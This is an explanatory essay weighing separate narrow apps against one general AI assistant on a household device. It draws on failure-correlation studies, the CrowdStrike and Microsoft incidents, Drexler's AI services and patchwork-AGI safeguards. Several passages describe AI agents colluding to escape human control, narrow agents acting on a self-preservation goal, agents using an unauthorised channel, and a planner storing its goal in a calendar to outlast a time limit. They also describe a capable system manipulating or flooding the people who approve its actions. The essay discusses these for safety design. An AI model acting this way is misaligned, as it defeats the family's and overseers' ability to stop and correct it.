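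Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that programs written by different people for the same job fail independently. Some engineers wanted to run several such programs side by side and accept the majority's answer, a method known as N-version programming. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 tests. Then they ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly checked program.

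Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of these cases. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that testing removes unusual mistakes more easily than common ones.

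Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally concluded that the result might not apply to other programs, and that extra versions could still make a system more reliable, though less than if the versions failed independently. The family's apps probably share fewer mistakes than 27 programs for one job, because a calendar and a door lock need different code. But the developers may all use the same software libraries, and if they also use one base model, its flaws affect every app.

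Observation can't show that real apps are as independent as the calculation assumes. At 3 in a billion, we would expect to see one five-app breach if we watched about 300 million households for a year. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* reaches the same conclusion about life-critical software. It says that experiments can't establish independence at very low failure rates and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to replace them. It is therefore better to estimate the chance of losing everything by starting with the faults that the apps share than by multiplying the apps' separate risks.

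### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Language models have made it much cheaper to write several versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with this again. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined whether models from different companies make different mistakes, using two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. Two good models often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair had got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

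| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Random choice is a low standard, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would probably attract people too. But it is also discouraging that models agreed more often when they came from the same company or shared a basic architecture. More accurate models agreed more often too, even across companies and architectures. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.9 per cent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A family that chose the best available model for each app might therefore get less variety than it would expect from the brand names.

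A simulation of hiring in the same paper shows how inaccurate the multiplication can be. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, each applicant would have a 0.75<sup>20</sup> chance of getting no interview, or about 0.3 per cent. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview. Some of these were presumably weak candidates whom any sensible recruiter would reject, so shared errors don't explain the whole gap.

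Having one app's model check another's work is an obvious safeguard, but shared mistakes weaken it. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others, it overrated less accurate models because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. Voting has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong.

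These results are about wrong answers, so they are more relevant to accidents than to break-ins. For the medication app, a few lines of ordinary code that reject any dose above the prescribed maximum would be a better check than a second model.

### The update that stopped the hospitals

In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software crashed millions of computers. Falcon monitors computers for signs of an attack. It includes some AI models, but the fault was in its ordinary code and didn't involve them. Falcon is also fairly narrow in the number of tasks its users can request.

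CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. A new type of detection rule had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The tests missed this because they accepted anything in the 21st field. The first rules CrowdStrike sent to customers also accepted anything there, but on 19 July the company sent out one that required a particular value. Falcon tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist, and crashed.

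This error in an ordinary app would have crashed only that app. But part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor every other program. When that part failed, it crashed the whole computer, including programs that had been properly isolated from one another.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Someone still had to repair each crashed computer by hand. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

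*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 dealt directly with patients, including fetal monitors and systems for viewing medical images. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, though about 8 per cent took more than two days. The researchers scanned the hospitals' internet connections, so they could tell that a service had gone offline but not whether a patient came to harm.

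The hospitals had many separate programs, but a single fault stopped many of them at once. Mac and Linux computers were unaffected because the faulty update was only for Windows, so having different operating systems did protect against the fault. The kitchen device has only one operating system, but its maker can at least keep every app, including security software, out of the kernel.

The maker could also copy two of the changes that CrowdStrike made afterwards. CrowdStrike now sends this kind of update to a small group of computers first and extends it in stages if nothing goes wrong. It also lets customers decide when and where to install the update. If the kitchen device's maker updated 1 per cent of households on the first day, a similar mistake would crash one device in a hundred. The same precautions would protect buyers of the assistant just as well.

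### One key for every mailbox

El-Mhamdi and colleagues, in arguing against connected services, cite the 2023 intrusion at Microsoft, which shows what an attacker can do with a shared component. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official American investigation, describes how it worked. When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, the login system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. Microsoft kept separate keys for personal accounts and for organisations, and a key for one type of account should not have worked for the other.

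Customers then asked for one place where their software could look up valid keys of both kinds. Microsoft provided one, but didn't properly update the code that had to tell the two kinds apart. A hacking group that investigators link to the Chinese government had somehow obtained a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for personal accounts. Because of the flaw, the group could use it to open practically any account on the service.

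The group entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. This was a tiny part of what the key could open, presumably because the group was spying on particular people, so the number of victims greatly understates how much the shared flaw had exposed.

The two login systems were separate until a convenience feature connected them. The same could easily happen to the kitchen platform. If its maker let the family sign in once for all five apps, a thief who stole that login could use every app without breaking through the isolation between them.

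A shared component can also be hard to replace once everything depends on it. Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but it was still replacing such keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them that year after a major outage linked to the process. When it cancelled the stolen key in June 2023, the intruders almost immediately began trying to trick users into letting them back in. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that Microsoft took this as a sign that they had lost access. Because one key had opened all those mailboxes, Microsoft could shut the intruders out of them by cancelling it.

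### Switching off one app

Being able to stop one app without losing the other four is most useful when the family suspect a problem but aren't sure. Suppose losing any one service for a day does 1 unit of harm, and a corrupted lock app would do 20 units a day. Stopping the lock app is worthwhile if the chance that it is corrupted is above 5 per cent (1 ÷ 20). If the family can stop the lock function only by switching off the whole assistant, they lose all five services, so they would leave it running until the chance was above 25 per cent (5 ÷ 20). This difference disappears if the assistant might do 20 units of harm in each of its five jobs, because the possible harm is then 100 units and the threshold is 5 per cent again (5 ÷ 100).

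With separate apps, no program has to control everything. El-Mhamdi and colleagues compare limiting each component's rights to the separation of powers in a constitution, which keeps one person or group from making the laws, carrying them out and also judging cases. On the device, the app that prepares a large payment doesn't need the power to approve it.

They also recommend having several compatible versions of each component. Their example is the AT Protocol, a set of technical rules for social media that lets different organisations store posts, label them and choose which ones a user sees. If medication apps used a common format for the dose list, the family could replace a faulty app within minutes, and switching it off would cause them little disruption.

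A second version can also help decide when to stop. Knight and Leveson describe how the Airbus A310 used two programs to control parts of its wings and disconnected the system if their results differed too much. Around Gothenburg, Swedish railway signals turned red if two programs disagreed. This method doesn't require knowing which program is right, but it misses any mistake that both programs make. It also requires a safe way to stop. A train can wait at a red signal, but a pill dispenser that stops at every disagreement may withhold a heart medicine.

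### Apps that need one another

Being able to stop one app is less useful if others depend on it. The pharmacy errand uses four apps, and if the family switches off the calendar, the lock app no longer has the courier's arrival time. Errands that need several apps also break down more often. If each of the four works 99 per cent of the time and they fail independently, all four work at once about 96 per cent of the time (0.99<sup>4</sup>). As the family relies more on such errands, they will be more reluctant to stop any of the apps, much as Microsoft was with its keys.

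Designers can limit this dependence by making each app do its basic job on its own. The lock should still accept a code typed at the door, and the medication app should keep its own copy of the dose list. The family also needs to know what to do without an app. Tully and colleagues note that hospitals are often badly prepared to work without their computers and that medical errors become more likely when they have to. The family could test whether they would manage by occasionally switching off one app for a day.

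### A switch for the assistant

A general system can also have limits and an off switch. If opening the door is a separate tool, the operating system can remove that tool while the assistant keeps reading mail and paying bills. This would be enough if only the door function were faulty. If something had corrupted the model itself, the family would need to stop the whole assistant with a switch that it can't override.

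One switch has an advantage because the family doesn't have to work out which part is at fault. With five apps, they might switch off the calendar when the problem is in the mail app. Even professionals can find it difficult to locate the source. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the Exchange intrusion, using an alert it had written for a log available only with a more expensive licence. Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had used stolen passwords or infected devices, and took ten days to discover that they were forging tokens.

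But the platform can have a master switch too, since the operating system can stop all five apps at once. The platform's owners can stop some of the apps or all of them, while the assistant's owners can shut down the whole system but can't stop part of it as reliably. They can partly make up for this by keeping the most important service outside the assistant. If a cheap separate alarm also reminds the grandmother to take her pills, the family has much less reason to hesitate before switching the assistant off.

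## When separate apps together do what a general system does

With five separate apps, the family does the planning. If a capable orchestrator takes over the planning, the five apps, unchanged, can do much of what the general assistant does.

### Moving to another city

None of the five apps can plan a move to another city. The mail app can draft a letter to the landlord and the banking app can pay a deposit, but neither has a list of the other steps in a move.

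Suppose the family adds a planner that runs on a language model and asks it to get them to another city by the end of June. The planner works in a loop. The model chooses a step, and the planner sends a request to one app and adds the answer to its notes. The model then reads the notes and chooses the next step.

| Step | App | Request | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mail | Find the notice period in the lease | One month |
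| 2 | Mail | Write to the landlord and to three moving companies | The cheapest company is free on 24 June |
| 3 | Calendar | Check 24 June | Free |
| 4 | Banking | Pay the company's $400 deposit | Paid |
| 5 | Medication | Count the remaining pills | They run out on 25 June |
| 6 | Mail | Ask the pharmacy for an early refill | Ready on 20 June |
| 7 | Door lock | Create a code for the movers | Works on 24 June only |

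The fifth answer changes the plan because the grandmother's pills run out the day after the move. The medication app has only the date the pills run out and the calendar has only the date of the move, but the planner has both in its notes.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same arrangement in office work. One agent finds company filings and market news, another extracts the figures and a third calculates trends. An orchestrator assigns these jobs and combines the results into a financial analysis that none of the agents could have produced alone.

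Some part of the system has to supply the knowledge that moving house involves a lease, a van and a pharmacy. If a developer wrote the steps in advance, the planner is another narrow app, which can organise a move but not a wedding. If a language model works out the steps from the request, the planner can also organise the wedding or an appeal against a tax bill. The platform is then a general system, judged by what users can ask for, and most of its generality is in the planner.

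This makes testing much harder. If each of five apps offers four functions, testers have 20 functions to check. A seven-step errand can call those functions in 20<sup>7</sup>, or 1.28 billion, sequences. Most make no sense, but the rest are still far too many to test.

### Drexler's services

Some researchers see this kind of composition as a route to safe general AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that AI could come to do everything people do without anyone building a single general agent, an outcome he called comprehensive AI services. Rohin Shah's summary of the report describes a service as an AI system that must finish a limited job within a set time and with set resources. Drexler's main example is translation. A superb translation system might need to know a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology, but its job is to turn one text into another, and long-term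 plans would not help it do that.

A fixed set of services would leave gaps, so Drexler adds a service that develops new services. It is itself made up of services with limited jobs. Some interpret a request and ask for clarification, others design and test a product, and others monitor it in use. If the family wanted help with a move and no suitable app existed, these services could train a new one or combine several old ones. The collection could then handle any task, even if each service could do only one.

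In this model, agents are optional products. The development services can supply one for a job that needs it, such as driving a car, but the agent doesn't have to improve itself. Drexler points out that self-driving cars don't learn individually. Their manufacturer collects the whole fleet's experience, trains a new version centrally and can test it before sending it to the cars. A thousand cars gather experience a thousand times as fast as one.

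Drexler argues that a collection of services able to do everything need not be a single powerful agent. In decision theory, an agent is rational if its choices are consistent enough to fit a single scale of value, called its utility function. Drexler accepts that each service may be rational in this sense, but says that a group of rational agents need not share a utility function.

When apps decide by majority vote, their combined preferences may not fit any single scale of value, as a standard example from voting theory shows. Suppose three apps vote on a moving day. From best to worst, the mail app ranks the days Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday; the calendar ranks them Tuesday, Wednesday, Monday; and the banking app ranks them Wednesday, Monday, Tuesday. Two of the three rank Monday above Tuesday, two rank Tuesday above Wednesday, and two rank Wednesday above Monday. A scale that fit all three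 majorities would have to score each day higher than itself, which is impossible.

So a set of services doesn't have to act as one agent, but it still might. A planner that scores every option by a single standard removes the cycle and gives the whole set a consistent goal. Drexler says the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need more study.

### Who combines the services

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that combining many limited modules to do unfamiliar tasks would itself take a broad understanding of the world. A service trained to do this, such as the planner in the kitchen example, might be dangerous, because if it pursued a goal, it could use all the other services to reach it.

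Ngo also expected companies to reduce human involvement because people are slow. Shah describes AI services making the decisions that need quick reactions, while people keep the important strategic ones. Ngo doubted that this would give people much control. He argued that an AI adviser that did nearly all the thinking would in effect be the chief executive, and the people would be its board of directors, able to stop it. His comparison fits the move quite well, because a family that approves a finished 60-step plan has chosen the destination, but the planner has made most of the other decisions.

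Drexler and Shah also disagree about performance. Drexler expects broad systems to work best when developers build them from well-focused parts. Shah expects a single general agent to outperform separate services at most tasks once someone can build one, because in computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole have beaten systems assembled from parts. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a single agent and a divided system completed almost the same share of tasks, but both ran on general models, so the result is weak evidence about how truly narrow parts would perform.

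Wei Dai, commenting on Shah's summary, asked why someone wouldn't assemble the services into a general agent as soon as that became possible. A planning service might normally write plans for people to approve, but someone in a hurry could remove that step and have machines carry out the plans directly. Shah suspected Drexler would reply that such an agent wouldn't be much more capable than the services around it, so it couldn't take over the world. That might partly reassure governments with services of their own, but it wouldn't protect a family from an agent whose approval prompts their teenage son had switched off.

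Nate Soares, who researches AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people want), posed a dilemma for Drexler. If developers split an advanced AI into services, either the services lack what makes intelligence powerful, or one of them is generally intelligent enough to raise the whole alignment problem again. The two kitchen planners are examples of these outcomes. The planner with a fixed list of steps is safe but can't cope when the moving company cancels. The planner with a language model can cope, but its developers still have to align it.

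The dilemma is a good reason not to call a platform narrow merely because most of its parts are, but it doesn't show that a general part is equally dangerous whatever it controls. A planner that can only propose steps to the family can do less harm than one that controls the bank account, even if it reasons just as well. Limiting a system to proposals offers less protection against the far more capable systems Soares was concerned with, which might persuade people to approve almost anything.

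By 2023, Drexler had revised parts of his case in response to language models. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single kind of model could translate, summarise and write code. He thought this partly supported his view, because general models had turned out to be easy to adapt to focused roles. But he conceded that general agents now seemed easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them. He still considered one powerful agent riskier and harder to develop than an equally capable organisation of task-focused agents.

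In the arrangement he came to favour, several systems propose plans, others look for flaws in them, and people choose. For the move, two planners might each submit a schedule with its costs and risks. A third system, with no memory of earlier jobs, would criticise both, and the family would pick one. This answers Soares better than the original model did, because it allows the parts to have general intelligence. It does depend on the proposers and critics being different enough to catch each other's mistakes, and the shared errors that Kim and colleagues found across companies are a reason to doubt that they would be.

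### General ability without a general agent

Drexler described services that people deliberately organise. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider what might happen if nobody is in charge. They define AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do. Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that it may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has that ability alone. The agents would pass each task to whichever of them had the best skills or tools for it, partly because specialists are often cheaper to run.

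The change could be gradual, as agents acquire skills, or sudden, if someone introduces a better orchestrator. An overnight update to the kitchen planner could greatly extend what the device can do without changing any of the five apps that reviewers had approved. Tomašev and colleagues also think general ability could arise without a central orchestrator, because agents could find one another in directories and borrow or buy each other's skills. So removing the planner doesn't keep the platform narrow if any app can call any other.

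People can also be part of the patchwork. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a network as AGI in a weaker sense if it hired people for narrow or physical jobs but set the objectives itself. Hiring people weakens some of the limits that hardware seemed to guarantee. For example, a planner that can write letters and pay bills can hire a locksmith to open a lock that has no motor for software to control.

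Developers can measure how general a single AI system is with a standard set of tests, but there may be no clear moment when a network of agents becomes general. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. Investigators could also look for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of data.

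Their safeguards come in four layers. The kitchen column in this table applies each idea on a small scale.

| Layer | Example | On the kitchen device |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the market | An agent registers a role, which fixes what it can access | The planner can request a dated door code but can't open the door |
| Safety of each agent | Overseers can stop an agent and the work it has delegated | Stopping the planner also cancels a payment it has scheduled |
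| Monitoring | Overseers track exchanges between agents in real time | The device alerts the family if the apps exchange far more messages than an errand needs |
| Regulation | Law assigns liability for harm that agents cause together | The planner's maker pays for a loss that no single app caused |

The need to stop delegated work is easy to overlook. If the family switches off the planner on 10 June, the movers still have a booking and a door code that will work on the 24th. The operating system needs a record of everything the planner has started; otherwise, the switch stops only the planner. Tomašev and colleagues also want a safe way to resume, in case the interruption was a mistake.

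They think a network could be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can regulate the exchanges between agents without understanding what happens inside a model. This is one of the better arguments for the platform, and it is strongest when the apps do much of the reasoning and have to communicate to get anything done. If one planner does all the reasoning and the apps only carry out its orders, the messages show what it requested but not why.

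The proposal hasn't been tested in practice, and Tomašev and colleagues say that many of its measures still need development. The layers are robust together only if they fail largely independently, which is doubtful if the agents and the programs that monitor them run on the same base model. Safety checks also take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose customers to careless ones unless the market rewards caution. Whoever controls the central registry and the emergency brakes could misuse them, and so could a network of agents that seized control of them.

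### Collusion and combined misuse

An orchestrator links apps because somebody has asked it to, but AI systems might also collude, which means cooperating against the interests of the people who use them. Bengio and colleagues argue that if two agents can reach their goals more easily by working together at people's expense, cooperation is the rational choice, even if nobody programmed them to cooperate.

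They see this risk with both general and narrow agents. A narrow agent may lack the skills to escape human control, but if it has the goal of preserving itself, it might cooperate with another agent that has those skills. A narrow scope that makes each agent safer on its own may then not make the pair safer. The risk may be greatest between copies of one model, or between a model and its improved successor, since they may have the same goals.

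The argument requires agents with goals of their own. A lock app that turns a motor when it receives a valid code has no goal that cooperating with the calendar app would serve. Five apps that call the same general model are a more serious case, especially if each of them plans and acts over long periods. Tomašev and colleagues list a shared base model as an advantage for coordination because it makes disagreements within a group less likely. It would also make coordination easier among apps that people want to keep separate.

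Drexler describes collusion as fragile and easy to disrupt. He thinks designers can prevent it by using agents with different knowledge and roles, making them compete, and giving critics no memory of earlier dealings that could have built trust. A platform can do this more naturally than a single assistant.

Closing the channels between apps may not be enough. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high by watching the market, without exchanging any messages. And the OpenAI agents that METR investigated used a channel that nobody had authorised.

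People can also misuse several AI models together even when each is safe by itself, as Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. A company that reviews apps one at a time can therefore approve apps that are each safe but unsafe in combination. The maker of a single assistant has a similar problem, since its customers can also use other companies' models. In 2026 experiments on defences against hijacking, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent separately still left a few attacks that succeeded only because the agents were connected.

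### Four features that make an agent

The planner would be an agent even if none of the apps were. Bengio and colleagues describe how a system they designed to have no goals, which only estimates how likely an answer is to be true, could become part of an agent. A user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve some aim, have another program carry out the answers, and report the results back to it. The whole arrangement would then pursue a goal, even though the question-answering system hadn't changed.

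The kitchen planner has four features that together make the apps act like one agent. The platform's designers can remove any of them, but each removal makes the planner less useful to the family.

| Feature | How to leave it out | What the family loses |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting goal | End every job after a fixed time | Errands that take weeks |
| Shared memory | Give each app only the data for its own step | Connections such as the one between the pills and the move |
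| Free choice of the next step | Follow a list written in advance | The ability to deal with surprises |
| Action without confirmation | Ask the family before each important action | Time and convenience |

A planner can keep a goal even if the operating system erases its notes every night. According to Bengio and colleagues, pursuing a goal requires a persistent state, a record of what the system is trying to achieve. That record can survive outside the notes. If the planner has put "continue arranging the move" in the calendar, it will find the entry the next morning and carry on. Shah similarly suggests that trained agents may be able to plan over longer periods if they have access to external memory. To enforce a time limit, the designers would have to control every place where the planner can leave text for itself, including draft emails.

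Shared memory is easier to limit than to abolish, because the planner has to carry results from one step to the next. But it doesn't need all the apps' data. To arrange the refill, it needs the date when the pills run out but not the name of the drug or the illness, so the medication app can return only the date. This protects the grandmother's privacy and gives a hijacked planner less to reveal, but it also makes the planner less likely to detect something unexpected, such as a medicine that has to stay cold on the journey.

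Designers can restrict the planner's choice of next step by requiring it to write a complete plan before it reads any outside material, as ACE and CaMeL do. This works for errands that go as expected, but a move rarely does. If the moving company cancels, the planner has to stop and ask the family for a new instruction. As a compromise, designers can let the planner choose freely among harmless steps, such as comparing quotes, and fix in advance the steps that spend money or open the door.

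Confirmation is the most dependable of the four controls because it can work even if the designers misunderstand the model. Like the bank's cap on transfers, the approval check should be out of the planner's reach. For example, the bank could hold a payment until someone confirms it on a phone. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a capable system might manipulate the people who approve its actions or produce more requests than they can check. The platform should therefore ask only about actions that are high-stakes or hard to reverse. If a move takes 60 steps and ten of them send a letter, spend money or unlock the door, the family is much more likely to read ten requests than 60.

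A careful maker could impose the same limits on a general assistant, but the assistant has all four features unless its maker removes them. Five unconnected apps have none of them as a group until someone adds a planner. The platform can preserve this difference by treating the right to call other apps as a separate permission that no app has by default. Otherwise any of the five could become the planner with its next update.

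## Fragmentation, usability and the reasons apps get merged

If no app on the platform may call another, the family has to move information between them by hand. People who tire of that work will look for a program to do it for them, and that program needs access to everything the platform was keeping separate.

### One appointment, four apps

The grandmother's clinic writes asking her to choose one of three dates for a check-up, list the medicines she takes and pay a $60 fee in advance. Her grandson uses four of the five apps to deal with the letter.

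| Step | App | What he does | What he copies from another app |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mail | Reads the letter | Nothing |
| 2 | Calendar | Finds a free date and enters the appointment | Date, time, address |
| 3 | Medication | Opens the list of medicines | Nothing |
| 4 | Mail | Replies to the clinic | Chosen date, list of medicines |
| 5 | Banking | Pays the fee | Amount, account number, reference |

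He changes apps four times, copies eight items, and gives two approvals, one by sending the reply and one by confirming the payment.

The platform could save him the copying by letting the apps pass data to one another, with a permission request for each transfer. The errand needs four transfers: from mail to the calendar, from the calendar back to mail, from medication to mail, and from mail to banking. With a single assistant, he gives one instruction, then approves the reply and the payment if the family has kept those two confirmations.

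| | Four apps by hand | Four linked apps | One assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of app | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Items copied by hand | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Approvals | 2 | 6 | 2 |

Linking the apps removes the typing but triples the number of approvals. It may also be slow, since in tests by Wu and colleagues, isolation roughly doubled the time taken by requests involving several apps.

If each of the four apps succeeds 98 per cent of the time and they fail independently, the errand succeeds 92 per cent of the time (0.98<sup>4</sup>). If the grandson also miscopies one item in a hundred, he gets all eight right 92 per cent of the time, and the whole errand succeeds only 85 per cent of the time.

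The assistant avoids the copying mistakes, but it still has to do four jobs. If it gets each right 98 per cent of the time, it also completes 92 per cent of errands. The grandson has an advantage because he sees the result of each step. If he notices every failure and retries each one once, with the same chance of success, the apps complete 99.8 per cent of errands, leaving aside his copying mistakes. He will certainly notice if the bank rejects the payment, but he may not notice a wrong date in the calendar until his grandmother has missed the appointment, which could harm her more than many break-ins would.

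### What generality is good for

Carlsmith, who recommends specialised systems for safety, also explains why people will want general ones. Employers prize people with broad skills, such as chief executives, military generals and good personal assistants. General systems also adapt better when a task changes. For example, a factory would rather not buy new robots each time it redesigns its product.

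Two of his examples resemble the kitchen device. People carry one iPhone instead of a separate torch, camera and microphone, because several devices are less efficient to make and store. And it's easier to have one personal assistant than one for email, another for scheduling and a third for travel, because somebody has to coordinate the specialists.

The iPhone supports the case for the platform more than the case for the assistant. It merged the hardware, as both kitchen designs do, but its camera and banking apps are still separate programs with separate permissions. Carlsmith repeats the researcher Ben Garfinkel's point that a phone's torch and camera are worse than the best separate ones. People accept this because the phone is always in their pocket. They may well accept a mediocre general assistant for the same reason, even if each narrow app does its job better.

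The personal assistant is the harder example to reconcile with the platform design. An employer who hired five people and forbade them to speak to one another would be in the grandson's position, carrying messages between them all day. But employers do limit what an assistant can do, for instance by letting her prepare payments but not sign them.

Carlsmith also warns that any safety strategy based on limiting a system's abilities may become obsolete, because developers have strong incentives to make their best systems more capable. A family satisfied with five apps this year may change their minds once their neighbours have an assistant that books every appointment without help.

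### Why companies merge their products

Companies have reasons of their own to combine apps. El-Mhamdi and colleagues review the economics of vertical integration, in which a company owns several stages of production instead of buying from others. Buying from outsiders has transaction costs, such as finding a supplier, agreeing on terms and checking the result. If the terms are hard to write down, owning the supplier may be cheaper. Studies of the chemical industry support this, and a study of the Swiss electricity sector found that integrated companies coordinated their investments better and took less financial risk.

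On the kitchen platform, the makers of the mail and calendar apps would have to agree on a format for appointments, who fixes it when it breaks, and who pays if a patient misses a check-up. A company that owns both apps can settle these questions internally.

Software companies also benefit from network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it or related products. For example, a calendar that already contains everyone's appointments is more useful than a better one that is empty. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite Facebook, which bought Instagram and connected it to its other services, and Microsoft 365, whose connected office programs helped Microsoft promote its AI assistant, Copilot.

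They reply that what suits the company may not suit anyone else. Integration gives a few companies market power, and it can spread one failure to every customer, as the stolen Microsoft key could have done. They accept that a country might want to own a whole supply chain for security, and that a system may gain resilience by doing everything itself, but others may still be worse off if they depend on it.

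These replies show that merging has downsides for society, but they don't give the grandson a reason to keep typing. He gets the convenience immediately, while the risk is small in any one year and falls partly on other customers. Unless regulators or the platform's owner intervene, the apps are likely to merge even if everyone would be safer with separate ones.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also consider the objection that specialisation harms workers, who get bored and lose their sense of purpose when they repeat one small task. They answer that software doesn't suffer this way. But the family has the repetitive job of carrying data between the platform's narrow apps, so they take on some of that boredom.

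### Stein's paradox

There is also a mathematical argument for learning from all the data together. Suppose each of the five apps estimates one number from imperfect measurements, such as how far some habit of the family's differs from the average household's. Suppose the measurement errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a spread of 1. The obvious method is to use each measurement as it stands. Stein's paradox, a result from the 1950s, is that with three or more numbers another method always does better overall. It multiplies every measurement by the same factor:

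factor = 1 − (n − 2) ÷ (sum of the squared measurements)

With measurements of 2, −1, 1, 0 and 2, the squares add up to 10 and the factor is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. The method therefore changes each 2 to 1.4 and the −1 to −0.7. Whatever the true values are, the total squared error is smaller on average than with the obvious method, even if the five numbers are unrelated.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues call the argument very compelling and suggest that it may partly explain why models trained on all sorts of data perform so well. Recommendation systems, for example, predict what one person will like far better if they also learn from people with similar tastes.

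Their first objection is that the theorem ignores the cost of computing, which may be much higher for the combined method. Scientists, for example, have organised themselves into specialised fields rather than all studying everything together. Their second objection, which is more important for safety, is that the theorem assumes all the data are safe to learn from. Combining data makes it easier to identify people by cross-referencing, and it lets an attacker who poisons one part affect every estimate.

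The theorem also doesn't guarantee a smaller error for each number, only a smaller total error. The estimates for mail and the calendar might improve while the one for medication gets worse, and a company that measures average accuracy would count that as an improvement.

### Do narrow programs do the job better?

If narrow apps were clearly better at their jobs, families would have a reason to put up with the copying. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that specialized systems outperform general ones. Their co-authors include Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of the idea that language models will lead to human-level AI. They reason that a system with limited resources can devote less to each task if it must cover many. Training on several tasks at once can also cause negative transfer, where learning one task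 makes the system worse at another. Their main example is AlphaFold, which was built only to predict the shapes of proteins. They doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry could match it.

This is a position paper without new experiments, and its more theoretical argument proves little about household apps. It relies on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, that no learning method is best for every possible problem. But the family cares about only a few of those problems, and a similar objection applies to Shapira. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks helps when the tasks have a common structure. Reading a clinic's letter, finding the date in it and extracting a dose are good candidates for shared training because they all depend on understanding language. In the puzzle experiment by Michaud and colleagues, networks learned the hardest task only when they also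 practised easier ones.

Goldfeder and colleagues also want a different kind of specialisation from the platform's. They count a large model as specialised if it sends different questions to different parts of itself. That may improve the answers, but the model still has a single set of permissions. Their goal is a system that can quickly learn to outperform people at any human task, unlike a lock app that can learn only about locks.

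*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) reports measurements from a branch of computing called satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and looks for values that make the formula true. Engineers turn many practical problems into such formulas, including checking circuits and working out which software packages can be installed together. The usual solvers accept any formula, but Green and colleagues had a coding agent write new solvers for each of 189 types of formula. The agent saw 80 per cent of the examples of each type, and the researchers kept the rest for testing.

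For each type, they compared the specialists with the best of the winners of the four most recent SAT competitions. A solver's score on a formula was its running time, or 20 minutes if it had not found a correct answer within 10 minutes.

| Result | Specialised solvers |
|---|---|
| Types of formula on which they beat the best general solver | 121 of 189 (64%) |
| Average improvement in score | 12-fold |
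| Average improvement, including time to check the answers | 5-fold |
| Average cost of making one | $37 |
| Average time to make one | 1.5 hours |

Many of the gains came from recognising the original problem behind the formula. One solver detected that its formulas described rooks on a chessboard, so it could determine without a search that there were more rooks than the rows could hold.

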